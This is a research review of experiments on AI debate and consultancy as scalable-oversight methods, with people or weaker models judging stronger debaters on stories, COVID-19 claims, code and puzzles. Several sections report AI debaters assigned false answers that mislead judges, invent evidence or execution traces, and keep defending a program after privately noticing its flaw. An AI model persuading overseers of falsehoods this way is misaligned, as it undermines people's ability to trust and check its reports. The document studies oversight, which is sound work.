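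The researchers then tried GPQA, where GPT-4 alone scored below 40% and so had more room to improve. They had the impression that the debaters knew too little to build a persuasive case. Next they used GPT-4 debaters to help a weaker judge, Claude 2, but its accuracy on tasks such as MMLU was no better than when it answered alone. They attributed this to the judge's poor ability to weigh arguments and suggested trying again with the next generation of models.

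Debaters assigned a wrong answer also conceded more often on these datasets than on long stories, and rewording the prompts didn't solve the problem. These concessions can't explain why debate failed to help, since a concession should make the judge's task easier.

These trials are weak evidence that debate needs an evidence check. They compared debate with models that answered alone, and Kenton and colleagues later found that debate can beat consultancy on such tasks without beating direct answering. The trials also used models from 2023, which are far behind current ones.

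### Cited sources that the judge can't open

Claims about the real world are a closer test of unverified evidence, because debaters can cite facts that the judge can't look up. Rahman and colleagues used 121 claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had labelled the claims true or false by comparing them with scientific articles. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and judges could ask questions during the debate.

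The arguments contained citations, but judges could not open the sources. For each claim, the researchers collected web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side, and had GPT-4o expand the search snippets into longer text. They instructed the consultant to put key evidence inside a tag that stood for "verified evidence" and to add the web address. The model applied this tag itself, so the tag did not show that anyone had checked the evidence. Some of the model judges were instructed to treat evidence as verified if it had both a tag and an address, so an invented finding could easily pass. Even string matching against the sources would have proved little, because some of them were misinformation.

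Judges gave 448 verdicts under each protocol. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Debate's ten-point lead is as large as its leads in the two main experiments where human judges couldn't see the story but had verified quotes. This shows that people can benefit from hearing an opposing debater even without verification. It doesn't show that verification is worthless, because the questions, debaters and judges were all different.

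The lead was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for the sceptics. The 4.7-point lead is not statistically significant, and neither is the difference between the groups (p = 0.13).

The order of the experiment probably favoured debate. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and perhaps more careful. They didn't know much more about the claims, since their accuracy before the debates was only 1.8 points higher. Measuring each group against its own starting point reduces debate's lead from about 10 points to 8, but it can't correct for the debate judges being better at weighing arguments.

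Debate also beat consultancy for every type of model judge that Rahman and colleagues tried. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.7% after debates, 19 points more than after consultancies. GPT-4o scored 69.8% after debates, and 78.5% when it played a person whose background and beliefs the debaters knew.

### People and models judging little-known science

Carro and colleagues ran experiments in which no evidence could be checked. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten developments such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. They took the true statements from reliable sources but had no domain experts verify them. Claude Opus 4.5 argued without source text, in three rounds of up to 100 words. The researchers told participants not to consult the internet, chatbots or books.

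The debaters had to stick to a consistent view of the world, even a false one. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely gave up on research into them. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. Its opponent had to maintain that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and replied that you can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who had never heard of Concorde could rely only on what the debaters said.

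Each participant judged a single debate or consultancy. Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 in consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. These changes do not establish that debate helped. The final accuracies differ by 8.9 points, with a margin of error of about 15 points, and the debate group started ten points lower. If its members had mostly been guessing, guessing again would have moved their accuracy back towards 50% even if the debate had no effect.

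Another 232 people read the same kind of debate and gave individual verdicts before discussing it in a group. The table adds them to the 92 people above and shows the COVID-19 experiment for comparison. The counts are calculated from percentages in the two papers.

| Experiment | Verdicts | Accuracy before and after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman, consultancy | 448 | 61.4% → 60.0% | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
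| Rahman, debate | 448 | 63.2% → 70.1% | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Carro, consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Carro, debate | 324 | 48.5% → 58.6% | 25 of 157 (16%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |

In Carro and colleagues' study, people were about twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one after a debate. After a consultancy, they changed right and wrong answers at about the same rate, as they would if they were guessing again. The debates therefore moved people towards the right answers, even though nobody could check what the debaters wrote.

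Debate did not correct a larger share of wrong answers than consultancy in either experiment. It did better because more of the people who started with the right answer kept it. A judge who has the correct answer and meets a dishonest consultant hears only the case against it, whereas in a debate someone also defends it. Consultancy also left people more confident. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after consultancies, even though accuracy didn't improve, and from 58% to 68% after debates in the main condition.

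Carro and colleagues tested only one model, Claude Sonnet 4, under both protocols. Its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debates and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancies. The 2.4-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy is well within the margin of error. Unlike the human judges, this model answered most questions correctly at the start, so the debaters could confuse it on more questions than they could help it with.

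The researchers also told the judge model to adopt a true or a false belief about each topic, so that it would start out wrong about half the time. Consultancy moved its accuracy towards 50%, from 92% to 75% with true beliefs and from 11% to 21% with false ones. Debate moved the judge slightly further towards its assigned belief, so its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with true beliefs and fell from 13% to 8% with false ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed under either protocol. The judge may partly have been following its instructions, which were to speak from the assigned belief and also to revise that belief if the arguments were strong enough.

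The other models judged only debates, so their results can't show whether debate works better than consultancy. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved its accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. It was right 68% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first and 27% when it came second, so it was mostly responding to the order of the arguments.

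### How much of the lead comes from assigning wrong answers?

If debate leads mainly because wrong consultants talk people out of right answers, the size of the lead must depend on how many consultants are wrong. Let r be the share of consultants who argue for the correct answer. Let s be the judge's accuracy when the consultant is right and w the accuracy when the consultant is wrong. Then

consultancy accuracy = r × s + (1 − r) × w

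Experimenters set r, the share of consultants who argue for the correct answer, to about 50%. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges were right about 84% of the time with a correct consultant and 37% with an incorrect one. If those two figures stayed the same, debate's lead over consultancy would shrink quickly as r rose.

| Consultants who are right | Consultancy accuracy | Debate's lead (debate at 70.1%) |
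|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 9 points |
| 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| 84% | 76% | −6 points |

Even with verified quotes, judges' accuracy in consultancy depends on how often the consultant is right. In Michael and colleagues' experiment with human experts, judges were right about 60% of the time when the consultant was wrong, and their overall accuracy implies about 88% when the consultant was right. Consultancy would have matched debate's 84% if about 86% of the consultants had been right.

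Kenton and colleagues used data from their nine tasks to examine the effect of *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would choose itself. Instead of generating new transcripts, they kept only the existing consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when it answered directly. Gemini's direct answers were correct on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the image questions.

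Debate's lead disappeared in open consultancy, where consultants chose which answer to defend. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either, and the weaker judges did better with open consultancy. The debates hadn't changed, because both answers have an advocate whoever chooses first, so the whole shift came from using consultants who were usually right. The shift occurred with and without a passage check, so debate's lead over randomly assigned consultants does not reliably show which protocol would give a user more correct answers.

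The simple calculation above probably slightly overestimates how well consultancy works. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate with consultants who had chosen a wrong answer themselves than with those who had been assigned one. The researchers suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, so its mistakes are harder to spot.

A judge with high overall accuracy can also miss the errors that matter most in training. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, a judge who agreed with every open consultant would score 84% without catching a single mistake, and a model trained on its verdicts would learn to repeat the wrong answers in the other 16%. Kenton and colleagues compared the protocols on the questions where Gemini Pro 1.5 had chosen the wrong answer. Judges were much more likely to reject that answer after a debate than after a consultancy,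 but debate made them somewhat less accurate when the model had chosen correctly.

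## Can debate help judges assess code that nobody runs?

In the main debate experiments on code, judges could see the program but could not run it. Researchers ran the programs only to score the verdicts or prepare the debaters. Debate helped some of these judges and made no difference to others, and in one study judges were usually less accurate with debate than with consultancy.

### Non-programmers judging programs

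*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots at New York University with judges who had no programming experience. For each question, judges saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to pick the output the function returns. The functions came from HumanEval and APPS, two collections of programming problems, and GPT-4 invented a plausible wrong output for each question. Judges could question the models and use a web search box, but they had no tool for running code.

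Five people judged ten debates and ten consultancies in each pilot, all on the same four questions.

| Pilot | Questions | Model arguing | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HumanEval | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | APPS (harder) | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Debate trails by three verdicts in total, which is too few to mean much. The high scores in consultancy are more informative, because they show that the dishonest consultants failed to fool the judges. One function counts the sentences that begin with "I", and a consultant had to argue that it returns 1 for "Hello world". When the judge pressed for a reason, the consultant resorted to a "metaphorical" reading of the code.

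Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned a function that looks as if it converts a number to another base. A working converter would turn 8 into 22 in base 3, but the published code subtracts the base at each step instead of dividing by it, so it returns 222. Judges had to choose between these two answers, and running the code once would have shown which one it returns.

In the second pilot, the researchers gave the honest model an execution trace, a record of how the variables change as the function runs. The dishonest model received a version that another copy of Claude had rewritten to support the wrong answer. The true trace could help the honest model argue, but the judges saw neither trace and had no way to tell the true contents from the forged ones. The traces made little difference because the models kept making obvious mistakes.

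The researchers dropped the project because they couldn't get the models to lie persuasively. On easy questions, Claude 3 Opus refused to mislead the judge or switched to the correct answer, while GPT-4 Turbo made vague arguments. On harder questions, the honest side also made too many mistakes. The researchers say they don't count this as a negative result for debate, which seems right.

It also raises the worry that a dishonest expert could invent its own consistent rules for Python, just as a debater can make up the contents of a story the judge can't read. The pilots didn't get far enough to test this. Judges could have looked up the real rules, but they averaged just one or two searches per session, and some searched only for a variable name.

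### When both programs are wrong

In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (February 2026), Elasky and Nakasako let the debaters write their own answers and choose what to defend. GPT-5-mini debated with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge. Some debates had two proposers, each with an answer, and others had one proposer and a critic. The tasks were Python functions from BigCodeBench+, a cleaned-up version of an existing benchmark, and ARC visual puzzles. The judge saw the proposed answers and the speeches. PyTest, which runs a program against a set of tests, supplied the correct labels for the code.

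Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. In that one condition, GPT-5-mini was the single proposer on ARC, and each speech was the best of four drafts. The judge was right 80.1% of the time after debate and 75.0% after consultancy. In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the proposed answers did at least as well as judges who also read speeches.

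Debate hurt accuracy most when both proposers had written faulty code. In those cases, GPT-5-nano gave the right verdict 62% of the time after consultancies and 11% after debates. Overall, it endorsed 30% of wrong programs when it saw no speeches, 39% after two consultancies and 90% after a debate between two proposers. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Running the programs would have given the judge a reason to reject both.

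However, some of those "wrong" programs may have been correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which the same two researchers published with Naman Goyal in May 2026, attributes the 90% figure to faulty tests and ambiguous specifications. One task asks for a series covering a range of dates, with both ends included. From 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test expected nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. A review of all 1,140 tasks in the original benchmark flagged problems in 646.

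Faulty tests can't explain the whole result. Only eight of the 16 conditions involved code, so at least three of debate's 11 losses were on ARC, where an answer is correct if it matches a hidden grid exactly. The tests would also have to mislabel a very large share of programs to account for the 51-point gap between debate and consultancy. But the episode shows that running a program settles a dispute only if somebody knows the correct output.

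### A critic who may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports better results with a simpler arrangement. A proposer writes an answer, and a critic, which is another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, which is close to the open consultancy of Kenton and colleagues, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

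The code tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+, and the puzzles were the 120 evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Hidden tests determined whether a program was correct. According to the prompts, the participants can't see these tests, and the judge should trace the program step by step on an example. During a debate, language models could therefore check a program only by predicting what it would do.

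The main measure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. Let a be the share of all verdicts in which the judge accepts a correct answer, r the share in which it rejects a wrong one, and e the share in which it errs either way. Then

F1 for correct answers = 2a / (2a + e)

F1 for wrong answers = 2r / (2r + e)

macro-F1 = the average of the two

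The next table works this through for Qwen3.5-122B debating before Qwen3.5-35B. The scores in the lower half are calculated from the published error rates.

| Share of all verdicts | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program accepted (a) | 70.2% | 70.3% |
| Wrong program rejected (r) | 10.3% | 17.6% |
| Correct program rejected | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Wrong program accepted | 16.0% | 8.7% |
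| **Score** | | |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 87.9% |
| F1 for correct programs | 88% | 92% |
| F1 for wrong programs | 51% | 74% |
| Macro-F1 | 70% | 83% |

Nearly all the improvement came from rejecting wrong programs. The judge accepted about 61% of them after consultancy and 33% after debate.

About 74% of the programs were correct, so a judge who accepted everything would score 74% for accuracy but only 42% for macro-F1. Macro-F1 is a good measure for that reason, but it also makes debate's benefit look larger. A gain of about 14 points in macro-F1 here corresponds to about seven points in accuracy.

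### When does the critic help?

Debate raised macro-F1 substantially for three of the five pairings and had no detectable effect on the other two. The critic's score in the table is based on how often it was right to agree or disagree.

| Task | Debater and judge | Critic | Judge with answer only | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
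| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 86% | 66% | 69% | 83% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 72% | 77% | 91% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 74% | 62% | 62% | 77% | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 73% | 79% | 78% | 79% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 74% | 73% | 74% | 74% | −0.2 |

The experiment could have failed to detect gains of up to about three to five points in the last two rows. So debate clearly helped one of the three judges on code.

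*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes that debate helps only when the critic is better at classifying answers than a judge who sees the answer alone, and the judge works through the critic's objection for itself.

The scores fit the first condition well. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic outscored the lone judge by about 12 to 20 points. In the last pairing they scored about the same, and the gpt-oss critic scored roughly six points lower than the judge it was supposed to help. Every debater in the study was better at checking answers than at writing them, including those whose critiques didn't help, so that advantage isn't enough to make debate useful.

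A further test used the same debates but varied the judge and its instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, to trace an example, and to show a failing input before rejecting a program. The researchers had noticed judges inventing bugs under this prompt. In one case, both debaters correctly accepted a program, but the judge ruled that it corrupted a list by using −1 as an index. The line just before had excluded that case. A simpler prompt dropped the original's instructions to distrust, trace and show a failing input.

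| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 69.2% | 83.3% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 77.4% | 84.7% | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80.5% | 83.7% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 82.0% | 83.9% | 1.9 (not significant) |

The score after debate barely changes, while the score after consultancy rises by up to 13 points. The original prompt made the weaker judge worse at assessing a program on its own, which inflated debate's lead, so 7.3 points is the better estimate of that lead for this pairing. When the judge was as capable as the critic, the critic had little to add.

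Adding more argument for the same side was not a substitute for the critic. In a preliminary test with the 35B judge, adding an independent consultant changed macro-F1 by about two points, which was not significant. Further rounds of debate didn't help either. The judge scored slightly higher when it saw only the answer and the critic's first assessment (84.6%) than when it saw the full debate (83.3%).

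### Checking or deferring?

The researchers tested the second condition by having Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking, for example by tracing the code or constructing a counterexample. The table shows how often the judges had done so.

| Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's first assessment | Full debate |
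|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The three judges that benefited from debate nearly always did some checking. The other two checked much less once a critic was present and tended to restate the debaters' claims. However, gpt-oss-20B scored about the same in debate as in consultancy despite checking far less, so its accuracy may not have depended on its visible checking.

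The two conditions also failed in the same two pairings. Five pairings are too few to tell whether both conditions are necessary or whether weaker models lack both abilities.

A later analysis casts more doubt on the second condition. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) reported the judges' recall, the share of relevant cases a judge identifies, separately for critics who were right and critics who were wrong. For Qwen3.5-35B, recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that the judge was probably mostly rubber-stamping the critic, although some drop is to be expected because problems that fool the critic are probably harder for the judge too.

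That is hard to reconcile with a judge that checked its work in 98% of the correct verdicts sampled. One explanation is that a language model's trace can look like a check without working as one, because the model may make errors that lead to the result it predicted. The output of an actual run doesn't depend on that prediction. Critics also wrote faulty traces. In one debate, a critic traced a correct program but left out a step that reduces a counter, and reported an output of −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. Across the three code pairings, critics rejected a correct program in 3% to 11% of cases.

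### What one run would have settled

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* illustrates the two conditions with one debate that went well and one that went badly. In both cases, the paper's commentary does not match the full transcript.

The successful debate was about a program that builds trees. A tree here is a set of n numbered points, called vertices, that branch out from vertex 1, the root. The subtree of a vertex consists of that vertex and all the vertices below it. Given n and a target s, the program must print a tree whose subtree sizes add up to s, or print "No" if there isn't one.

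The total is smallest when every other vertex hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree then has size n and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has size 1, so

minimum total = n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

The program rejects only targets below n. The subtree sizes of a tree with three vertices add up to at least 5, so for n = 3 it should also reject 3 and 4. Given n = 3 and s = 3, it prints "Yes" and a tree with subtree sizes 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5.

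A judge who saw only the program accepted it after retracing the examples in the problem. After the debate, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total was wrong and rejected the program. In the transcript, the critic's official position was that the program was correct, although the commentary credits the critic with supplying the lower bound. In what look like working notes in the record of its first speech, the critic derives that bound, 2n − 1, and notices that the program wrongly accepts n = 2 and s = 2. It then resolves to keep defending the program because the instructions forbid changing position. The judge may have read those notes or found the problem by itself, but in either case it had to overrule the critic to reach the right verdict.

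Running the program once with n = 3 and s = 3 would have exposed the error, since adding the printed tree's three subtree sizes shows that they don't total 3. Running the problem's own examples wouldn't have exposed it, because the program gets all three right. The program has a second bug, which the debaters and the judge all missed. It misnumbers some of the vertices it adds, so for n = 7 and s = 17 it prints a tree whose subtree sizes total 19.

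The unsuccessful debate was about "Blocked Points", a problem from the programming-contest site Codeforces. On a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, the task is to find the smallest number of points to block so that nobody can walk in unit steps from a point within distance n of the origin to one farther away. The examples give 4, 8 and 16 for n = 1, 2 and 3. The program rounds n up to a power of two and multiplies the result by four.

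The program in the transcript tests for n = 0 and correctly prints 1. The critic objected that the program fails at n = 0, but was attacking a different program, one that prints 4 × n, and the judge was right to say so. The commentary wrongly describes the objection as correct and claims that the judge dismissed it by inventing the test for n = 0.

The judge was still wrong to accept the program, which first fails at n = 4, where it prints 16 instead of the correct 20. Twenty points inside the circle have a neighbour outside it, so blocking those 20 is enough. Each can also be paired with its own outside neighbour, and at least one point in every pair has to be blocked, so blocking fewer than 20 is not enough.

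The judge checked several inputs, including n = 10, for which it listed 64 as both the program's output and the expected answer. But blocking 56 points is enough. The judge had taken the expected answer from the formula it was supposed to be testing, and it gave its verdict with 99% confidence.

Running the program at n = 0 would have refuted both the critic's objection and the commentary's account. Running it at n = 4 would have printed 16, but only someone who knew the correct answer was 20 would have noticed the error. Besides the ability to run code, the judge in this debate needed a test case with a known answer or a slow but reliable program to compare against.

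The macro-F1 scores don't depend on these two descriptions, because the scores come from comparing verdicts with the hidden tests. The checking rates are less certain, because they are based on the same kind of model-written reviews that the commentary drew on, and no human had tested how reliable those reviews were.

### Mathematics, and a dispute over the measure

The June 2026 update by Elasky and colleagues added olympiad-style mathematics problems with known final answers. The May paper had left such problems out because models often reached a correct answer through bad reasoning, so an honest critic could attack the reasoning and still be wrong about the answer. The first version of their post reported that models did this even on competition problems only a few months old. The new mathematics results therefore show whether judges get the final answer right, but reveal little about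 whether they can follow a proof.

The table gives debate's lead in percentage points for all eight combinations of task and judge.

| Task | Judge | Lead over consultancy, accuracy | Lead over consultancy, macro-F1 | Lead over answer only, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8 | 14.0 | 18.7 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.9 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | 2.5 | 15.5 | 4.9 |
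| Mathematics | gpt-oss-20B | 5.0 | 6.4 | −0.4 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 1.5 (n.s.) | 3.4 | −5.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.6 | 14.1 | 17.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-20B | 1.3 (n.s.) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Code | Qwen3-4B | 0.6 (n.s.) | −0.2 | 1.0 |

(n.s. = not statistically significant.)

Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. On mathematics, though, much of that lead came from consultancy making judges worse. Qwen3.5-35B scored 64.1% when it saw only the answer, 53.5% after the proposer defended that answer, and 69.0% after a debate. For gpt-oss-20B, debate did no better than showing the judge the answer alone, and for Qwen3-4B it did worse. Anyone grading answers could leave out the proposer's defence, so the last column is the more useful comparison.

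Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiments with human debaters, objected that macro-F1 could favour debate automatically. Judges tend to agree with a lone consultant, and the measure penalises a judge who gives mostly one verdict even if both judges are only guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating what guessers with the same rates of agreement would score on the Qwen3.5-35B code task. The guessers would differ by about one point, compared with 14 for the real judges. They also used Youden's J, which is zero for any guesser:

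J = share of correct answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected − 1

Debate's lead on this measure was significant in the same five rows. The direction of the result therefore holds up, but the accuracy column better shows how many more verdicts a judge would get right with debate.

Michael also objected that a critic who is free to agree is part of a grading system, not an opponent in a debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that their protocol isn't adversarial. Nobody in it was assigned a side, and a critic did best by assessing the program correctly at the start. But debaters had to keep to their position, so the critic in the tree debate kept defending a program after noticing it was faulty. The made-up traces in these transcripts may have been honest mistakes, at least at first. A debater who wins only by convincing the judge would have a stronger reason to make up traces deliberately,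 and these experiments don't show how a judge who can't run the code would cope with that.

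## How much does running code help?

Running a program on one input shows what the program outputs for that input. It doesn't show whether the output is correct or what the program would do with a different input. One wrong output proves that a program is incorrect, but a correct output rules out failure only on that input.

As the "Blocked Points" debate showed, a run exposes an error only if the judge can recognise a wrong output. A judge who doesn't know the expected output can run two programs on the same input. If the outputs differ and the problem has only one correct answer, at least one program is wrong, but the run doesn't show which. If the outputs match, both programs may contain the same mistake.

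### Who picks the input?

Suppose that a faulty program fails on a share p of inputs and the judge runs it on k inputs picked at random. Then

chance that at least one run fails = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a program fails on one input in a thousand, 100 random runs expose the fault about 9.5% of the time, and it takes 2,995 runs to reach 95%. A critic who knows a failing input can expose the fault with one run. If half of all programs had a fault like this and the rest were correct, a program that passed 100 random runs would still be only 52.5% likely to be correct.

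How much the critic adds depends on how rare the failures are. The table assumes that the critic finds a failing input for 60% of faulty programs and that the judge always recognises a wrong output.

| Inputs on which the program fails | Caught by 100 random runs | Caught by 100 random runs and the critic's input | Added by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 85% | 22 points |
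| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 64% | 54 points |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0% | 60% | 60 points |

A judge who can run code hardly needs a critic when failures are common, but depends on one for nearly all detection when they are rare. The 60% figure is invented. Rare failures are probably harder for a critic to find too, so a real critic would add less in the bottom rows. A judge can also do better than choosing inputs at random by trying boundary cases, such as zero or an empty list.

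Running the code can also show that a critic has traced a correct program wrongly, because it gives the program's actual output on the critic's own example.

### Programs that answer a different question

A program can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn competition mathematics problems into harder ones, each with a program that computes the answer. The programs ran without errors, and another model screened the results. Experts then audited the questions and initially accepted 90.0% of those based on the easiest of three problem sets and 63.5% of those based on the hardest.

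Cheng and colleagues warn that a program written to answer a question may leave out one of the question's conditions, solve for the wrong quantity or contain an algebraic mistake. Running it on more inputs would then produce more wrong answers. A judge who writes code to check a debater's claim faces the same risk, because the code depends on how the judge understood the question.

### A calculator for the debaters only

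*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gave some debaters and consultants a calculator but the judge no tools. It used 100 grade-school mathematics questions from GSM8K, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku argued both with and without the calculator. DeepSeek-V3 argued only without it, because its tool use was unreliable.

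Their measure is how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth. Let p_T be the probability the judge gives the true answer when the agent argues for it, and p_F the probability the judge gives the false answer when the agent argues for that instead. The scoring rule in the paper simplifies to

agent score difference = 2 × (p_T − p_F)

The gap between the two probabilities was 68 to 71 percentage points in debate, depending on the format. It was 62 points when the judge was given no arguments, 61 when it read a single argument, and only 14 to 18 in consultancy, where the judge could ask questions. GPT-4o-mini could already answer many of the experiment's questions on its own, so debate added only six to nine points to the gap it reached without arguments.

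These figures combine agents with and without the calculator, and the paper reports no separate effect of the tool. The experiment was also unlikely to show a large effect. The researchers had a model write the wrong answers and told it that the debaters would have calculators, so it should prefer conceptual errors to arithmetic mistakes. A typical suggestion was to misread "4 more than last time" so that the order of events is reversed. A calculator can't expose this kind of error because it checks only the arithmetic, not whether the calculation fits the problem.

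### Judges with tools but no debaters

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave three tools to model judges that compare two responses without any debaters. One tool splits a response into separate factual claims and searches the web for support for each. The other two use OpenAI's code interpreter to check programs and mathematics. A language model first decides which tools suit the responses. If none do, the system uses an ordinary judge.

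The judge sees only the code tool's conclusion, not the raw outputs. The interpreter that reaches this conclusion is a language model that can write and run its own tests, and it may choose poor tests or misread the results.

| Responses compared | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems | GPT-3.5-Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
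| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |

On programming, tools raised the judges' scores by 34 to 40 points, but the judges started below the 50% they would have scored by guessing. Measured from 50%, the improvement is about 22 points. Each pair contained a correct reference solution from the dataset and a faulty one written by GPT-4, and every judge without tools preferred GPT-4's code. Findeis and colleagues suggest that models favour text resembling their own. The tools removed this bias as well as catching bugs.

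On long factual answers, a more detailed prompt helped almost as much as the tools. With this prompt, the judge writes its own answer before comparing the other two. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 63% to 78% without tools, and adding the tools raised it by only two more points.

Results in mathematics were mixed. On 116 GSM8K questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, judges with tools scored around 56%, and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tools scored higher. A GPT-4o judge may well write code that repeats the misunderstanding behind GPT-4o's wrong answer. On another mathematics dataset, the judge with tools scored higher than the judge with the detailed prompt.

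On easy programming problems, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9%. GPT-4-class judges were already right more than 97% of the time on these problems, and the researchers think the code tool added noise. The unreliable oracle in the fictional-world debates similarly made an accurate judge less accurate.

The researchers also read 30 wrong verdicts by judges with tools. In nine, the system had chosen the wrong tool, for example by checking facts when the better response refused an unsafe request. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

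### Learning to use the tool

Telling a model that it may run code does not ensure that it uses code well. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge with a Python interpreter. The resulting TIR-Judge can write code, read the output and write more code before deciding. In training, it earned the full reward of 1 only if it chose the right response, followed the required format and made at most three code calls, all without errors. A right verdict that broke any other rule earned 0.1, and a wrong verdict earned nothing.

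The table gives accuracy at choosing the better of two responses. TIR-Judge here is a version of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning without examples from a stronger model.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, no tool | Qwen3-8B, tool but no training | TIR-Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no tool | Gemini 2.5 Flash, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions a program can check | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 84.0% |
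| Competition mathematics | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| Short Python programs | 57.8% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 86.5% | 85.2% |
| CodeJudgeBench, a code-judging benchmark | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% | 66.5% | 66.3% |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 73.8% | 72.0% | 76.6% | 68.8% | 73.1% |
| Very hard science | 57.3% | 56.0% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 60.2% |

Without training, the tool made Qwen3-8B worse at judging code and didn't help Gemini there either. Judging a program by running it requires an input that would reveal a mistake and some knowledge of the correct output. The tool helped most consistently with instructions that one short program can check without either of these, such as writing a letter with a set number of words.

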